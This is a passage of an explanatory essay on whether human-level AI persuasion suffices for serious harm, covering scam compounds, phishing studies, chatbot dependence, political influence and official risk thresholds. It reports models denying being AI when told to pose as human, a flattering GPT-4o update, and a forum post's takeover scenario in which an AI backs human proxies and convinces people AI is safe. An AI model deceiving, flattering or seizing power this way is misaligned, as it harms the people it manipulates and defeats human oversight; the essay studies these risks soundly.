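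Most of these workers are not gifted manipulators. They learn from scripts and playbooks, and one survivor described copying and pasting the dialogue. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found and befriended the victims. The other 13% managed the operation, took over to extract the victims' money, and laundered it. The syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the extraction.

Thousands of workers with ordinary skill can therefore do enormous harm. The compounds also face the limits described in the second step, since the syndicates have to recruit, house and guard their workers and hide them from the police. The limit on cost is less clear. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a language model, although the price of running models has been falling.

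### Fraud against individuals

Fraud needs less skill than most other kinds of harmful manipulation, because fraudsters can choose their victims. Workers in scam compounds drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. A fraudster who could persuade only one person in 100 can still make a living this way.

Criminals already use AI to help them manipulate people. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. It translated messages, polished their tone and drafted replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In this case, the best documented of recent years, AI has made human manipulators more productive but has not replaced them.

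Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the befriending by itself. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for seven days. One was actually an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training in the scammers' approach. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the humans. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

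Those percentages correspond to about ten and four people. If even one volunteer did what the human asked but refused the AI, the difference would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and the human partners had never run a scam. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, so the trial does not show that AI outperforms them.

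The AI's lead may have come more from attention than from skill. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. The staff were chatting as part of their jobs, while the AI was available almost all day and always responded with interest. It made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but people accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, so the chats had contained recognizable signs.

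In phishing, a fraudster emails someone to get them to click a harmful link or give up a password. Targeted phishing tailors the email to the recipient. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early study led by Fredrik Heiding, compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, in a test on 112 volunteers. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with 101 people. The largest test, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), sent emails to about 7,700 university employees as part of the university's security training.

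| Study | Clicks on control or generic emails | Clicks on AI-written emails | Clicks on emails by skilled or targeting humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The tie in the second study is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, which gives each figure a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Czybik and colleagues found AI well behind, but they deliberately used small models that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card, so their result is a low estimate of what AI can do.

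Their experiment is also the clearest evidence that an AI can do more damage than a person while being worse at the task. A person needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 targeted emails, which got 24 clicks. The AI system took about 45 seconds per email, so in 12 hours it could have written 960, which would have got 96 clicks at a 10% click rate. Each AI email cost less than 3 cents, or about 30 cents per click, while a human writer paid £12 an hour would have cost about £6 per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

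A common objection to the sufficiency argument is that people and institutions adapt. For example, a second login check or a well-designed network can stop a theft even after someone clicks on an email. The university's staff may also have adapted. In two earlier training exercises, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked on generic emails. In the new study, 4.1% clicked on a similar email, though staff absences may explain some of the fall. The personalised emails still got more than twice as many clicks.

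Technical defences are uneven. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails, although good detection was possible. In a separate test on 381 emails, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms.

Romance fraud is harder to filter because most of the conversation is friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial scam conversations through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The tools flagged some of them, but always for irrelevant reasons, such as a joke misclassified as harassment. Asking a chat partner whether they were an AI did not help either, since three leading models instructed to pose as human denied being AI in all 300 tests.

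Adaptation will probably reduce the harm from any particular kind of AI fraud, but victims can lose their savings before it happens.

### Dependence on a chatbot

A person who comes to depend on a chatbot may neglect friends, work or medical treatment because of it. The chatbot needs very little skill at argument to cause this, but it has to be warm, agreeable and always available. Nobody has to intend the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, saying it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Rewarding approval had accidentally produced a mild form of manipulation, much as it did in Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users.

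The evidence of serious harm is mostly individual cases. Parents in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in the chatbots. These are allegations, and even a proven case would not show how common such harm is. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. It argues that people who wreck their lives in this way show that existing AI can already manipulate some adults. It accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and their illness may explain much of what the post attributes to the AI.

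Even if the effect is rare, the number of users makes it important. If a chatbot had 500 million users and seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 5,000 people. A person who harmed others at the same rate would have to befriend about 100,000 people to seriously harm one. The chatbot could do this much harm without being a better companion than a person, because it could keep far more people company than any person could.

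### Political influence

Political persuasion needs more skill than fraud, because a campaign cannot ignore everyone who resists. AI already has enough skill, at least in text conversations, where it has beaten professional canvassers and elite debaters. Getting voters to listen is harder, and the trial closest to everyday use, with eight weeks of covert argument, moved opinion very little. The argument that human-level skill is enough for serious harm is therefore weaker for politics than for fraud. A campaign usually has to move thousands of voters, whereas a fraudster can profit from a handful of victims, and the campaign's opponents can use the same tools.

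Competition between equals can still cause harm, however. Suppose AI makes a false rumour 10% more likely to spread each time someone passes it on. After 20 rounds of sharing, the rumour will have reached nearly seven times as many people as it otherwise would. If every faction has this advantage, perhaps none will win, but the public could gradually become worse at telling what is true. This is a forecast, and it is hard to test because people disagree about whether the internet has already had this effect.

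A manipulator could instead try to influence a few powerful people. Getting an official's attention is easier if the official already consults a chatbot every day, and one changed decision can matter more than thousands of changed votes. But officials have advisers, rivals and procedures that a paid participant in an experiment lacks, and none of the AI persuasion trials has tested such officials.

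### Help for an AI seeking power

The most extreme argument that human-level manipulation is enough for serious harm concerns an AI that wants power for itself. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such an AI could choose several ambitious people, help them rise, and put more effort into those who made progress, rather than win over a country in its own name. People have taken over countries before, so the post concludes that a more capable AI could help someone do it again. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and factories, and the post argues that this much power would be enough for an AI to build whatever it needed to stop depending on people.

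The post began as a reply to a friend who thought the market for power is roughly efficient. On this view, any easy way to gain power attracts competitors, and societies notice strange developments and resist them. People also become suspicious, unlike computers, which keep the same weakness until someone repairs it. The post replies that this market has often failed in a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for one.

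Another objection is that dictators were mostly lucky. The post replies that an open and ruthless desire for power is rare in general but much more common among dictators, so luck cannot be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but it compares dictators with everyone else, and the more useful comparison is with equally ruthless people who failed. Suppose one in 10,000 people that ruthless becomes a dictator. An AI that backed 100 of them without improving their chances would have about a 1% chance of getting even one dictator. It would need to back about 6,900 to have an even chance, and any of them could expose the plan. The argument therefore works only if the AI is much better than its proxies at planning or at creating a crisis, so matching human persuaders would not be enough.

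Several commenters doubt that words alone can do what the great manipulators did. One points out that Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games as well as talk. Another example is Daryl Davis, a black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and got some of them to leave. Davis's arguments probably mattered less than who was making them. The same words can also have a different effect when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI.

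Other commenters reply that AI can also produce voices, pictures and video, or persuade a charismatic person to speak for it. Workers in the scam compounds already routinely use face-swapping software for short video calls. An AI that works through people can use their physical presence, reputation and social position. But this brings back one of the limits that AI was supposed to remove, the need for accomplices, who can change their minds or go to the police.

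One commenter expects competition to spread power more evenly, because if AI gave everyone the same persuasive skill, more people would compete for influence and each would have less. A reply points out that a few companies own the expensive machines that run the AI and could use them to concentrate power instead. The outcome would depend on who controlled the best models and whether others could get something nearly as good.

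Another commenter asks what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. The proposed answer is that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. Persuasion would only be the first step in that plan, and the AI would need many other abilities to carry out the rest.

There is no documented case of an AI gaining power over a country or a large institution in this way. The historical examples show that human-level persuasion can contribute to a takeover, but not that it is enough by itself, because the dictators also had parties, armies and unusual circumstances.

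### How official thresholds treat human-level skill

AI companies and regulators have had to decide whether human-level manipulation counts as a severe risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track and graded each from low to critical. A year later, OpenAI rated its o1 model medium for persuasion because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as people's but did not outperform the best human writers. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium, so it treated roughly human-level persuasion as an acceptable risk.

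In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

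The new criteria suit sudden disasters better than a growing volume of ordinary crime. A flood of AI romance scams would not be a new kind of harm or happen instantly, though many victims would never get their money back. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's reasoning in a post for his newsletter about AI, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks the company is considering only everyday, reversible harms and that more capable models could cause worse ones. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, and suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

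Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A critical capability level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

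This definition does not mention human skill. The framework measures harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, so a model no better than a competent fraudster could reach the level if enough people used it for fraud. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) measures manipulation by randomly assigning people to interact with an AI model or to a group without one, then comparing their attitudes and behaviour.

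The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers who follow the code's chapter on safety and security must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

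The code also comes closer than the other two documents to the reasoning behind the sufficiency argument. It lists factors that can create or increase a risk, including how many people a model reaches, how easily an operator can run many copies of it at once, and the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer therefore could not dismiss the risk just because its model persuades no better than a person.

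However, the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Czybik and colleagues wrote their phishing emails with models that had at most 14 billion parameters and were far from the most advanced. These emails cost less than 3 cents each, and their click rate was nearly three times that of generic emails.
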